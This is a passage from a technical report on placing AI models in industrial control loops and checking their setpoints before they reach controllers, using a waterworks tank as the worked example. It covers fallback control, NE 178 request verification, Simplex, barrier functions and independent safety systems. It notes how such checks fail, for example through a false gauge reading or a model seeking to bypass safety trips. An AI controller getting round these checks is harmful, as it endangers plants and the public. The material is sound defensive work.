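| Control period | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms | 900 s |

On average, the server responds slightly faster than the PLC because it computes much more quickly. In the worst case, however, it takes more than four control periods, and a conveyor moving at 2 metres a second carries the bottle more than 4 centimetres before the correction arrives. The drive's model therefore needs to run in the PLC or right beside it.

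The water level in the waterworks' tank changes slowly enough to tolerate the delay of running the model in the cloud. Even with the pump at its maximum of 800 cubic metres an hour and demand at 300, the level rises only 3.5 centimetres in 126 seconds. Any argument against using the cloud here therefore needs a reason other than speed.

### Four places compared

CISA and its partners list examples of AI uses at each Purdue level. At Level 1, some modern PLCs and nearby edge controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. At Level 2, models search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and at Level 3 they predict maintenance needs or advise operators.

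The table has no row for the cloud. It also has no example of a Level 3 model that writes setpoints, which the waterworks wants. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because of latency.

*A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) gives a timing example for a site server in a production system. Services have one to two seconds to read from a stream of PLC data, compute new machine settings and write them back. The system must never act on data more than about two seconds old, and interlocks that need guaranteed timing stay in the PLC. The cloud receives a copy of the stream for storage and further analysis.

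| Place | Model that fits | Delay | Who can reach it | What an intruder could change | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the PLC | Small neural network or regression | About 1 ms per 64-neuron layer on one controller | Anyone with engineering access to the PLC | The model and the control program | The model needs no link |
| Device beside the PLC | Pre-trained network, for example for images | Tens of microseconds per layer on a small computer, plus the exchange with the PLC | Maintenance staff, and the maker if it updates the device remotely | The result that the PLC reads | The PLC loses one input |
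| Site server | Forecaster or optimizer that uses data from the whole plant | A budget of 1–2 s in the production system above | Site staff, and the supplier in supervised sessions | Proposals for every machine the server advises | The PLC continues without new setpoints |
| Cloud | Model of almost any size | 190 ms on average and 355 ms at worst in the remote motor loop, with no firm limit over the internet | The supplier, the cloud company and anyone who steals their credentials | Proposals for every connected plant | Every plant that depends on the service loses its model |

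A site server is probably the best place for the waterworks' model. The server can reach the historian's data, staff can patch it without stopping the pump, and an intruder still has to get past the output check. The PLC could also run a model this small, but every new version would require changing the program that controls the pump.

### Neural networks in PLC languages

Engineers write PLC programs in the languages defined by the IEC 61131-3 standard. One of these languages, Structured Text, resembles Pascal and can be used to write a neural network with some effort. Programs can't request more memory while they run, so the programmer has to fix the size of every array in advance.

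*ICSML* (Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos, 2022) describes a library for running a model on a programmable logic controller (PLC). An engineer trains the model on an ordinary computer, exports its weights to files and rebuilds its layers as arrays in Structured Text. The PLC then loads the weights and does the model's multiplications and additions as part of its normal program.

Memory is the first limit. The PLCs surveyed have from 2 kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes of memory, and a few have gigabytes. At 4 bytes per weight, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs takes about 1.05 megabytes. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers shrinks the layer to 266 kilobytes and cuts its running time by 60%, though it can reduce accuracy.

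The second limit is the scan cycle. On a WAGO PFC100 controller, each layer of 64 neurons added 1.09 milliseconds, so two layers take about 2.2 milliseconds. The measuring tool roughly doubled the running time, so these figures overstate the normal running time. On a small single-board computer, a standard machine-learning library ran an equivalent model 29 times faster than the PLC code did.

A model that can't finish within one PLC cycle can spread its computation over several. Doumanidis and colleagues ran a small image network this way with a 90-millisecond cycle and got a result after 13 cycles, or 1.17 seconds. The PLC stayed on schedule, but the result described conditions from more than a second earlier.

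Another experiment used a PLC connected to a simulated desalination plant. Every 100 milliseconds, a neural network on the PLC checked the last 20 seconds of two measurements for signs of an attack. The network had about 28,000 weights, which take 113 kilobytes, and classified 93.7% of cases correctly. In one example, it raised the alarm five seconds after an attack began. The plant's average output was 19.18 tons a minute with or without the network running, so the extra computation did not noticeably disturb control.

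Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues measured a Siemens S7-1516 in *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups* (2026). If a cycle exceeds the configured maximum time, this PLC enters its stop state, which halts every task, including control of the equipment. The maximum can be set to up to six seconds, but plants usually set it to a few milliseconds.

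Multiplying two 180-by-180 matrices took 5.47 seconds with straightforward code, close to even the six-second limit. Optimization reduced this to 1.44 seconds. A network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output took about 22 microseconds per answer.

Zamora-Arranz and colleagues also trained models on the PLC. Their optimized code trained the tiny network on 100 examples in 5.6 seconds and on 10,000 examples in more than nine minutes. They avoid overruns by limiting the number of training iterations per cycle. But each of the 1,000 iterations in the larger run took over half a second, so most control loops would need training split into steps smaller than one iteration.

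Training on the PLC keeps plant data on the premises and lets the model adapt quickly. It also changes the weights without anyone approving the data first, which makes it easy for an attacker to influence the model by falsifying data gradually. The waterworks should use its PLC for inference at most.

Doumanidis and colleagues argue that running a model natively on the controller improves security, because the plant doesn't need another computer with access to its sensor readings. The argument is sound for a small anomaly detector that rarely changes, but weaker for a model that needs several updates a year, since each update requires write access to the controller.

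A separate module, such as the Siemens TM NPU, is a compromise. The TM NPU plugs into the S7-1500 family and has a chip designed for neural networks. It only runs models trained elsewhere and converted to its format. The PLC can treat the module's result like a sensor reading, so a slow or crashed model doesn't have to delay the PLC's cycle if the control program never waits for the result.

### Whether an essential function can run in the cloud

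Operators sometimes need to close a zone's boundary completely, for instance when an attacker has entered the business network. IEC 62443-3-3 calls this island mode. The boundary can also close by itself if the firewall fails. In both cases the standard requires essential functions, such as control, to continue.

A function that runs in an outside cloud needs an open boundary, so it can't meet this requirement. A second internet connection doesn't help, because island mode closes both connections. The argument is logically sound, and opponents mostly dispute how it applies to particular systems.

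Supporters of cloud-hosted advanced control reply that their software only chooses setpoints, while a local PLC does the essential work of holding them. At the waterworks, the PLC would hold a flow of 400 cubic metres an hour without a connection. But if demand were 300, the tank would overflow after ten hours, assuming it had two metres to spare. Something on site has to keep choosing setpoints for as long as the boundary stays closed. If a simple local rule can do that, the cloud model only saves electricity and the plant can run without it. Otherwise, the model is part of an essential function.

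Other researchers have placed the whole control loop in the cloud. *Sugar Shack 4.0* cites a system that served three sites on different continents and compensated for variable network delays. Such compensation can predict the contents of a late message, but the prediction gets worse the longer the delay lasts, so it doesn't help much with a weekend-long outage.

Island mode is a deliberate defence, and an owner who would lose control of the pump by disconnecting will hesitate to use it when an attack makes it necessary. A professional cloud may well have fewer accidental failures than a server in a pumping station, but that does not remove this problem.

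A virtual programmable logic controller (PLC) is a software controller that shares a general-purpose server with other programs. Audi (2025) announced that it was using virtual PLCs from Siemens, including a certified safety function, in the body shop at its Böllinger Höfe factory. Siemens says the controller is "hosted in a remote data center", with its functions deployed on the shop floor. Audi's head of production, quoted in Assembly's *Audi Pioneers 'Virtually Controlled' Production in EV Body Shop*, calls the platform a "local cloud".

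Whether this satisfies the standard depends on where the boundary is. If the servers and the network leading to them are inside the factory's protected zone, the controllers keep running when the boundary is closed. Proponents are right that a virtual PLC needn't be remote. An owner can test this during a planned shutdown by unplugging every outside connection and checking whether the production line still works.

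A virtual PLC that passes this test may still be less steady than dedicated hardware. In experiments described in *Cloud-Fog Automation* (2025), virtual PLCs were as fast as real ones but prone to random delays from their network software. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) tested a software PLC that controlled a robot arm from a nearby data centre. The controller occasionally stopped, and someone had to restart the operating system under it. PROFINET, a common industrial protocol, also tolerated constant delay better than jitter.

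Some proposals avoid the conflict by using AI only to write the controller. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, want AI at the centre of industrial control but call direct, real-time control by AI "a proposition fraught with risk". In their design, an agent generates a conventional control program, and that program's fixed logic controls the actuators. Their demonstration ran such programs on a small computer, with three coloured lights standing in for a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. It shows that the workflow is possible but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a real factory. If the generated program runs entirely on site, losing the agent only delays the next change to the program.

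### A learned controller in a chemical plant

The best-documented example of a learned controller in regular use is at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The model controls two valves on a distillation column to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional automation could not control them adequately.

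The automation company Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It uses reinforcement learning, and it learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators spent the next six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The model got direct control only after that, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active.

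In early 2022 the model ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the model's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. Control Global reports that it has been in use for more than four years and has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage, and the 40% is an improvement over manual operation, not over a better conventional controller. Still, four years of routine production is much stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration. It supports using a learned model on a slow process with ordinary control underneath it, which is close to what the waterworks plans.

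According to an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not expected. They could return to normal control but weren't sure they were allowed to. The waterworks should give every operator on shift permission to switch the model off without asking anyone.

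### Products that need the vendor's cloud

Some industrial devices have AI features that only work online, so an owner can end up with cloud inference without choosing it. The effect of losing the connection depends on what the device uses it for. A drive that downloads an update once a month can probably run offline for weeks, but one that sends every reading to its manufacturer for analysis loses the AI feature immediately. Other devices run the model locally but stop when they can't verify their licence.

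CISA warns that a lack of transparency can hide functions that connect to outside systems. Before buying more devices, the owner should therefore disconnect a sample device for several days, restart it while it is offline, and record what stops working. The restart is needed because some products check their licence or fetch their settings only when they start.

### Detecting that the model has stopped

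CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control. At the waterworks, this fallback control should run in the PLC, where it keeps working if the model server, the output check or the network between them fails.

The PLC first has to notice that the model is missing. It can start a timer whenever it accepts a new setpoint and switch to fallback control when the timer reaches a limit. The physical process determines how long that limit can be:

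t < A × margin / |inflow − demand|

Suppose the water level in the tank can safely rise by one metre before fallback control has to take over. In the worst case, the pump delivers 800 cubic metres an hour at night, when demand is only 100, so the tank gains 700 cubic metres an hour. The limit is then 500 × 1 / 700 = 0.71 hours, or 43 minutes. A 35-minute timeout is within this limit and allows one of the quarter-hourly proposals to go missing without triggering a switch to fallback control.

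An attacker could send a high setpoint that passes the output check and then cut the connection, leaving the PLC holding that value. The timeout limits the damage because its calculation assumes the worst value. The timer should also start from when the readings behind the setpoint were taken, not from when the setpoint arrives. Otherwise, a network that stored messages during an outage could deliver an hour-old setpoint that looks new.

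### Holding the last value or moving to a safe one

Holding the last setpoint is reasonable until the timeout, since demand rarely changes much in half an hour. After that, the right response depends on the equipment. IEC 62443-3-3 requires a control system to be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. The usual options are to remove power, hold the last value or apply a fixed one.

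Cutting power suits a heater that could overheat. The bottle conveyor could hold its last command for three periods, or 15 milliseconds, and then return to ordinary speed control. No fixed flow rate is safe for the tank for long, because a rate of zero eventually leaves the town without water and a rate of 300 matches demand only on an average day.

The tank needs a simple rule that responds to the level. With the level *h* in metres, the PLC could calculate:

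setpoint = 300 + 200 × (2.5 − h)

If demand is steady at 400, the level settles at 2 metres, where the rule also gives 400. If it lasted long enough, a night-time demand of 100 would raise the level to 3.5 metres, and a peak of 600 would lower it to 1 metre. The rule does not account for electricity prices and lets the level vary more than the model would, but it needs only a working gauge and can run for weeks. If the gauge itself has failed, an operator has to take over.

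The PLC can treat a setpoint that the output check rejects in the same way as a missing one.

### A smooth handover

At the moment of the switch, the rule may calculate a setpoint very different from the one in use. For example, if the last setpoint was 500 cubic metres an hour and the level is 2.2 metres, the rule gives 300 + 200 × 0.3 = 360. An immediate drop of 140 cubic metres an hour could send a pressure wave through the pipe.

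To avoid the jump, the PLC temporarily replaces the 300 in the rule with the number that reproduces the current setpoint, which here is 440 (440 + 60 = 500). The PLC then lowers this number by 7 a minute until it reaches 300 after 20 minutes, and the rule keeps responding to the level throughout. Control engineers call this a bumpless transfer. When the level is close to the top or bottom of the tank, the PLC should move faster, because an overflow is worse than a jolt in the pipe.

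Returning to the model needs more caution. If an unreliable connection fails and recovers every hour, the pump could keep switching between two modes. The PLC could wait for four valid proposals in a row, which takes about an hour, and then ask an operator to confirm. If staff suspect an intrusion, the model should stay off until they have checked its server, even if its proposals look normal. They may also want to restore an earlier version of the model.

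### Staff who can run the plant by hand

Fallback control can fail too, and a serious attack may make the PLC untrustworthy. An operator then has to set the pump from a local panel and read the level from a gauge that doesn't depend on the network. In the worst case, the operator can safely leave the tank unchecked for at most the 43 minutes calculated above. That is manageable for one tank, but an operator responsible for twenty would have to check a tank about every two minutes. A utility that reduced its night shift because the model worked well may therefore have too few operators to control the tanks manually.

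To keep staff from losing their manual skills, CISA recommends written procedures and training in other ways of checking the model's output, such as vibration readings or an operator's senses. At the waterworks, an operator could learn to recognize an overloaded pump by its sound.

US policy discussions have also taken up the subject. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026 and based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argued that keeping infrastructure running during disruptions should be a central aim of AI security policy. One of its three groups of recommendations concerns resilience.

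Written procedures are of little use if nobody has tried them. The waterworks could switch the model off for one ordinary shift every three months and run the pump on fallback control. Once a year, an operator could run the pump entirely by hand for half a day, with a colleague ready to restore automatic control. Some of these exercises should take place at night or over a weekend, when fewer experienced people are on site.

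The exercises also test the fallback rule, which can become outdated just as a model can. If the town grows and average demand rises from 300 to 400, the tank will settle half a metre lower under the rule than the engineers intended. Staff might not notice this while the model is running, so they should compare the rule with current demand whenever the supplier retrains the model.

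## Checking model outputs before they reach a controller

The waterworks' model saves electricity only if its setpoints reach the pump, which requires a data path into the control network. Security specialists disagree about whether such a path should exist. If it does, something has to check the setpoints themselves, because a correctly signed message from an authorized server can still contain a setpoint that would make a tank overflow.

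### The dispute over the return path

The strict position is that data may leave the control network through a one-way gateway but none may enter. Adding a return path gives up the gateway's hardware guarantee, because software, which has bugs, must then tell good messages from bad ones. Earlier French guidelines took this position for the most critical plants. According to Help Net Security's *Strong security simplifies compliance for French operators of vital industry*, class 3 networks, such as those for railway switching, could connect to less critical networks only through hardware one-way gateways.

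NAMUR's open architecture also began with read-only access for outside applications (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025, *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept*). NE 178 then added write access, subject to checks. The aim is to return recommended actions to the control network in a highly automated way, without endangering the plant's availability or safety, according to Valve World Expo's announcement of NE 178.

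ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, now makes the answer depend on how critical the plant is. ANSSI's *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels*, published in November 2025, rules out any traffic from office networks to systems in class 4, the highest class. Traffic to classes 2 and 3 may pass through a gateway that does the following:

- lets data travel in one direction only
- accepts data only from listed sources
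- converts each message to a different protocol
- scans it for malware
- writes only to listed destinations, down to a single register in a controller

The inward path is also one-way, so an intruder who uses it receives no replies and cannot easily explore the control network. They can still send a bad setpoint. ANSSI's guide also calls for a harmlessness check on the plant side, but Wavestone's *Industrial cybersecurity* points out that the guide never defines this check.

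When a plant bans inbound network traffic, model recommendations still reach it through operators, who read a number on one screen and type it into another. This helps protect the plant because typing cannot carry malware and is too slow for an attacker to change much at once. But operators mistype numbers and can come to accept recommendations without thinking, and nothing checks what they enter.

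Whether a checked return path is reasonable therefore depends on how much damage a wrong value can do and whether the checking software is simple enough to test thoroughly. The path is reasonable at the waterworks, which sends one number at a time and has an independent switch to limit the damage. A lower electricity bill would hardly justify the path if a wrong setpoint could release toxic gas within minutes.

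### Verification of Request, step by step

Suppose the waterworks also supplies a village from a smaller tank. The tank has a surface area of 50 square metres, and its water level must stay below 4.0 metres. The pump can deliver up to 120 cubic metres an hour. The model outputs a proposed inflow every hour, and its latest output is 100 cubic metres an hour.

Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, describe the six steps of NE 178 and built a system that carries them out. Execution and feedback complete the sequence:

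1. Authentication and authorization: the system establishes who sent the request and whether that sender may make it. In the team's laboratory, an operator called Alice may adjust flow rates on one machine but not its motor speed.
2. Request verification: the system tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant owner has written, for example that no field is empty. A single false answer rejects the request.
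3. Mapping: the system translates "set the village tank's inflow to 100" into the data points to change. The sender never learns their addresses. A request type that the owner has not defined in advance goes no further.
4. Propagation: the request waits in a queue, sorted by priority and stored on disk so that it survives a power cut.
5. Acceptance: the system reads the plant's current state and decides whether the plant is ready for the change. The owner's rules might require automatic mode, no active warnings and a responsible person on site.
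6. Mapping verification: the system calculates the final value for each data point and compares it with the permitted limits. If any value fails, the whole request fails.
7. Execution: the system writes the values to the controller.
8. Feedback and logging: the sender learns what happened to the request, and the system records the result of each step.

The system has to read the current flow before it can check a request, because the request may be relative, such as "30% more". A 30% increase raises a flow of 80 to 104, but it raises a flow of 95 to 123.5, which is more than the pump can deliver.

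The all-or-nothing rule protects processes in which several values must change together. If a recipe requires two ingredients in a fixed ratio, raising one feed without the other spoils the batch. But approving all the changes together does not guarantee that they all happen. Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* demonstrates the scheme on a water tank. Its program closes two valves one after the other and assumes that both writes succeed. If the second write fails, the plant has carried out only half the request. The waterworks should read each value back from the PLC after writing it, and decide in advance what to restore if one is wrong.

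Zhao and colleagues tested one valid request and seven faulty cases on a laboratory plant module. The system set a stirring motor to the requested 700 revolutions a minute and returned the expected refusal or error message in all seven faulty cases. These included an unknown user, a missing description, an absent supervisor and a value out of range. One case only involved fetching a request from an empty queue. People entered the requests by hand because the cloud connection was unfinished, so the test shows that each step can refuse a request but not how the system handles a model's output.

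In the design, an optimizer that runs on the same gateway as the checks skips authentication because only the system's manager can install it there. The waterworks should not copy this exception, because an intruder could take over the optimizer after it is installed.

### The draft and the published recommendation

In 2024, Pakala and Diedrich drew on a 2022 article by Iatrou, Hoppe and Erni to describe NE 178, which was still a draft. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates the published version to 10 March 2025. That version keeps the draft's main sequence of authentication, verification, mapping, acceptance and mapping verification.

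The visible difference between the five-step and six-step accounts is the queue. Pakala and Diedrich do not mention it, and Zhao and colleagues criticize Pakala and Diedrich's journal version for leaving it out. Valve World Expo's announcement of the published document also lists only five steps, perhaps because a queue stores information and the list covers just the steps that process it. Zhao has belonged to the joint working group on Verification of Request since 2024, so the six-step account is probably more reliable.

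When a model's proposed setpoint waits in a queue, the final check has to use readings taken after the request leaves the queue, because conditions can change during the wait. Suppose the request for 100 arrives when the village tank is at 2.0 metres, then waits three hours because no supervisor is on site. With an inflow of 60 and an outflow of 40, the level rises 40 centimetres an hour and reaches 3.2 metres. The tank is now much closer to its limit, although the request is unchanged.

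In the draft, a sender who fails authentication gets no reply, so a stranger learns nothing from the attempt. The published recommendation also keeps internal plant information out of its feedback. A reply such as "rejected" is safe, but "rejected because the level would exceed 4.0 metres" reveals the limit to an intruder. The supplier needs that explanation to fix the model, and the plant can send it later through the ordinary data export.

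Zhao and colleagues note that NE 178 does not specify how to carry out each step. Existing products, from vendors including ABB and Emerson, are mostly proprietary. In December 2025, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International sought members for a new working group to develop practical solutions with NAMUR and ZVEI, the German electrical industry association (*Call for Experts*, 2025). For now, an owner can adopt the sequence from NE 178 but has to write its own rules.

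### Checks on the proposed value

The simplest rule is a list of variables the model may change. For the village tank, the list has one entry, the inflow setpoint. A request to raise the alarm limit to 4.5 metres fails immediately, even if the rest of it looks sensible.

A range check then compares the value with fixed limits, here 0 and 120 cubic metres an hour. It catches misplaced decimal points and confused units, but it can't prevent an overflow, because the pump can overfill the tank at a rate within those limits. If the village's outflow sometimes drops to 25, the upper limit would have to be no higher than 25 to ensure that the level never rises, and then the pump could not keep up with ordinary demand.

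A rate check limits how far the setpoint may move in a given period. If the waterworks allows a change of 50 in either direction each hour, a jump from 60 to 115 fails. The limit protects the pipes from pressure waves and gives operators time to notice a trend. The check has to measure the change from the last value the PLC accepted. If it measured from the last value the model proposed, a model could propose 120, which would be rejected, and then 115, which would pass because it differs from 120 by only 5.

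A proposal is fresh only if the readings behind it are recent and a sequence number shows that it is not an old message sent again.

NAMUR standardizes several of these checks in NE 194, a recommendation for connecting outside control applications to a plant's control system. It includes configurable limits, gradients and freeze times, and a watchdog that detects when the application has stopped responding. A freeze time is the longest a value may stay unchanged. If the model outputs 83.2 ten times in a row, its software may have crashed, leaving the last value in place. Steady demand can occasionally produce identical outputs too, so a freeze alarm should be investigated before the model is assumed to be at fault.

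With the inflow at 60 and the level at 3.2 metres, five bad proposals would fail at different points:

| Proposal | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Raise the alarm limit to 4.5 m | Permitted variables |
| Inflow of 150 | Range |
| Inflow of 115 | Rate of change |
| Inflow of 70, calculated from readings three hours old | Freshness |
| Inflow of 100, from current readings | None of these |

The last proposal is a permitted change of 40 to a permitted value, but it would put the tank over its limit.

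### Predicting the level

To catch it, the check has to calculate what the setpoint will do. With a level *h*, an inflow *q* held for a time *T*, and a surface area *A*:

predicted level = h + (q − outflow) × T / A

For an inflow of 100 cubic metres per hour, an outflow of 40 and a period of one hour, this gives 3.2 + 60 / 50 = 4.4 metres. The limit is 4.0 metres, so the check rejects the proposal. The tank can hold 0.8 × 50 = 40 cubic metres more water, and 40 leave during the hour, so the highest safe inflow is 80 cubic metres per hour.

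At a level of 2.0 metres, the same command gives 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2 metres, which is safe. A rule that checks only the number 100 cannot distinguish this case from the unsafe one.

The check could also replace 100 with 80 instead of rejecting it. This keeps the pump close to the proposed value and works reasonably well for a single value. However, it can hide a faulty model for months, because the plant appears to run normally while the check corrects most of the proposals. It also conflicts with the all-or-nothing rule when several values belong together. The waterworks should therefore reject the proposal and count the rejections. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, and three rejections in a day would be a sensible threshold here.

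CISA also suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. An anomaly detector is a useful addition, but it shouldn't replace the calculation, which false training data cannot corrupt.

### The general condition

The calculation assumed that the outflow stays at 40, the gauge is exact and someone can stop the pump instantly when the hour ends. A check for a real plant cannot assume any of this. It should accept a command only if, for every expected disturbance *d* in a set *D*:

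x(t) is in S for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and x(T) is in R

Here *x* is the state of the plant, *S* is the set of safe states and *T* is how long the command applies. *R* is the set of states from which a backup controller can keep the plant in *S* under any expected disturbance. The second half of the condition matters because a plant can be within its limits when it is already too late for the backup controller to keep it there, like a car one metre from a wall at full speed.

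Suppose that the village's outflow can fall to 25 overnight, the gauge can be 5 centimetres wrong, and the pump takes 6 minutes to stop once the backup controller takes over. In the worst case the level is really 3.25 metres, and the inflow continues for 1.1 hours:

3.25 + (q − 25) × 1.1 / 50 ≤ 4.0

The highest safe inflow is now 59 instead of 80. At 2.0 metres the proposal for 100 still passes, with a worst-case level of 3.70.

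The inflow also has a lower limit. At 2.0 metres, the lowest safe inflow is about 17 if the level must stay above 1.0 metre, the outflow can rise to 60 and the pump takes the same 6 minutes to start. A check only for overflow would let the model empty the tank.

Deciding what counts as an expected disturbance is hard. If the check has to cover the outlet valve closing completely, the outflow is taken as zero and the highest safe inflow at 3.2 metres is 34. That is below the ordinary demand of 40, so the model could not hold the level steady. A check that covered every conceivable fault would be very safe, but it would make the model useless. The owner has to choose the disturbances that occur often enough to plan for and rely on the high-level switch for the rest.

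### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. The complex controller runs the plant while the plant stays in the recoverable set *R*, the states from which the simple controller can still bring it back to safe operation. The decision logic switches to the simple controller just before the plant leaves *R*.

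At the waterworks, the model is the complex controller and the fallback rule in the PLC is the simple one. The safety proof covers the fallback rule, the decision logic and the description of the tank. It doesn't have to cover the neural network, which helps because nobody knows how to prove that a large one is safe.

The hourly check limits the inflow to 59 because it cannot intervene for an hour. Simplex also offers a way to relax this limit, by having the PLC read the level every minute and letting it interrupt the model at any time. The reaction then takes at most 7 minutes, including 6 for the pump to stop. Even at the maximum inflow of 120 and the minimum outflow of 25, the level rises only 22 centimetres in that time. With another 5 centimetres allowed for gauge error, the PLC can wait until the reading reaches 3.73 metres before it intervenes. From 3.2 metres, the model could run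 the pump at 100 for about 26 minutes before the PLC took over.

That freedom leads to more switching. If a model repeatedly reaches the threshold, control of the pump would switch back and forth several times a day, which wears out equipment and annoys operators. The waterworks could run the hourly check on its own server, to reject bad plans early, and put the one-minute monitor in the PLC. The monitor needs only a few lines of code and keeps working if the server fails.

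Simplex works only when a backup controller can handle the plant. Adding one is easy for a tank, but some chemical reactors can't return to simple control from every operating point the optimizer would otherwise use, so the owner has to keep the optimizer away from the most profitable points.

### Barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the model alone and then replaces it entirely. A barrier function restricts it gradually. It is a measure *b* of the distance to the unsafe region, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the tank's upper limit, *b* = 4.0 − *h*. The rule is that this distance may not shrink too quickly:

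db/dt ≥ −αb

The constant α sets how boldly the plant may approach the limit. The closer the level gets, the more slowly it may rise, and at 4.0 metres it may not rise at all. For the tank, the rule becomes a limit on the inflow:

q ≤ outflow + α × A × (4.0 − h)

| Level | Highest inflow at α = 0.5 per hour | Highest inflow at α = 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 90 | 120 (the pump's maximum) |
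| 3.2 m | 60 | 80 |
| 3.8 m | 45 | 50 |
| 4.0 m | 40 | 40 |

When the model's output exceeds the limit, a program called a safety filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value. For one pump, the filter takes the smaller of the output and the limit. If several valves interact, it solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted combination of settings closest to the model's output.

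The mathematics assumes that the filter adjusts the flow continuously. If it sets the flow only once an hour, α must not exceed 1 per hour. At α = 2, the filter would allow an inflow of 120 at 3.2 metres, and the level would reach 4.8 metres by the end of the hour. The limits in the table also assume a known outflow, so a conservative filter would use an outflow of 25 instead of 40.

A low α is safer against such errors but reduces performance. At 2.0 metres and α = 0.5, the filter blocks the inflow of 100 that the worst-case prediction allows. Finding a barrier function is also much harder when many variables interact or equipment responds slowly. For a single tank, the prediction is easier to explain to operators and works nearly as well. A barrier function makes more sense for a fast machine that needs many small corrections, such as a robot arm near a person.

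### When the check reads a false level

Suppose the gauge shows 2.0 metres when the tank really holds 3.2. From the false reading, the hourly check predicts a level of 3.2 metres for an inflow of 100 and approves it. The real level passes 4.0 after 40 minutes and would reach 4.4 by the end of the hour. If the gauge stays stuck at 2.0, the PLC's monitor never receives a reading of 3.73, so it doesn't switch. The barrier function, at α = 1, would even permit an inflow of 120.

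One false gauge reading makes all three methods fail, even if they are programmed correctly. More checks of the same kind don't help, because they use the same reading. The mass balance described earlier would soon expose a stuck gauge, but it can miss a slow drift. Only a device that detects the water independently of the gauge can stop the pump regardless of what the gauge shows.

### Why the safety system stays separate

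That device is the high-level switch or, in a larger plant, the safety instrumented system. If it fails independently of the output check, the two failure probabilities multiply. Suppose the model makes ten dangerous proposals a year, the output check misses one in 100, and the switch fails one time in 100. The expected number of overflows is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.

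Now suppose that the switch uses the existing level gauge to save money, and that the check misses proposals only because of false readings from that gauge. The switch then fails whenever the check does, and the expected number of overflows becomes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one per decade.

In such a calculation, IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, lets an owner credit a safeguard in ordinary control equipment with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, unless the owner builds the safeguard to safety standards. The owner would therefore have to assume that the output check misses one dangerous proposal in ten, whatever its test results. With an independent switch, that gives one overflow in a hundred years.

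The safety system's independence from the model should extend to the network. The model may only read from the safety system, preferably through a one-way connection, and should have no means of changing a trip limit or suspending a trip. CISA counts bypassing safety processes among the significant risks of adding AI to a plant. This risk remains even when a request for such access sounds reasonable, for example because safety trips are expensive and the model might predict which are false alarms.

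A model can affect a safety system without being connected to it. For example, an optimizer tends to fill a water tank when electricity is cheap, so the water spends more time near the limit. The high-level switch that used to operate once in ten years may now operate every year. Its chance of failing each time stays the same, so the expected number of overflows would rise tenfold. The owner should record how often the switch operates once the model is in use, and repeat the safety assessment if it operates more often than before.

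### Functional-safety standards for AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, requires developers to specify what a safety function must do and show that it does. A neural network fits this process poorly because its developers provide examples of correct behaviour rather than the rules that produce it.

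ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, addresses this difficulty by classifying uses of AI according to their relation to a safety function. At usage level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can influence it indirectly. At level D, the AI is separated and its behaviour controlled so that it cannot influence the safety function. The waterworks should aim for level D, though an optimizer that makes the high-level switch operate more often is arguably at level C. The document is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements for products.

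ISO/IEC 22440 is meant to contain the requirements. Belliardi listed its three parts as in progress in May 2026, along with the third edition of IEC 61508 and a separate standard on measuring uncertainty in AI systems. The drafts can still change, so a supplier can't yet truthfully sell a model as compliant with the finished ISO/IEC 22440. Belliardi also notes that AI in manufacturing must meet the current safety and security standards in the meantime. This is not much of a burden for the waterworks, because the components that keep the tank safe contain no AI.

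### Google's cooling controller

Google applied many of these ideas before most of the guidance existed. In 2016 its neural networks recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and operators decided which to use. In 2018 Google announced that a newer system, developed with its AI laboratory DeepMind, was controlling the equipment directly.

Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of data centre sensors to the cloud. Neural networks there predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the actions predicted to use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. It discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain. The local control system at the data centre then checks the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI control at any time and return to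 ordinary rule-based control.

The second comparison matters more for security because an intruder in the cloud could disable the first. Google also had its operators set narrower limits than the equipment required, giving up some savings for a larger margin.

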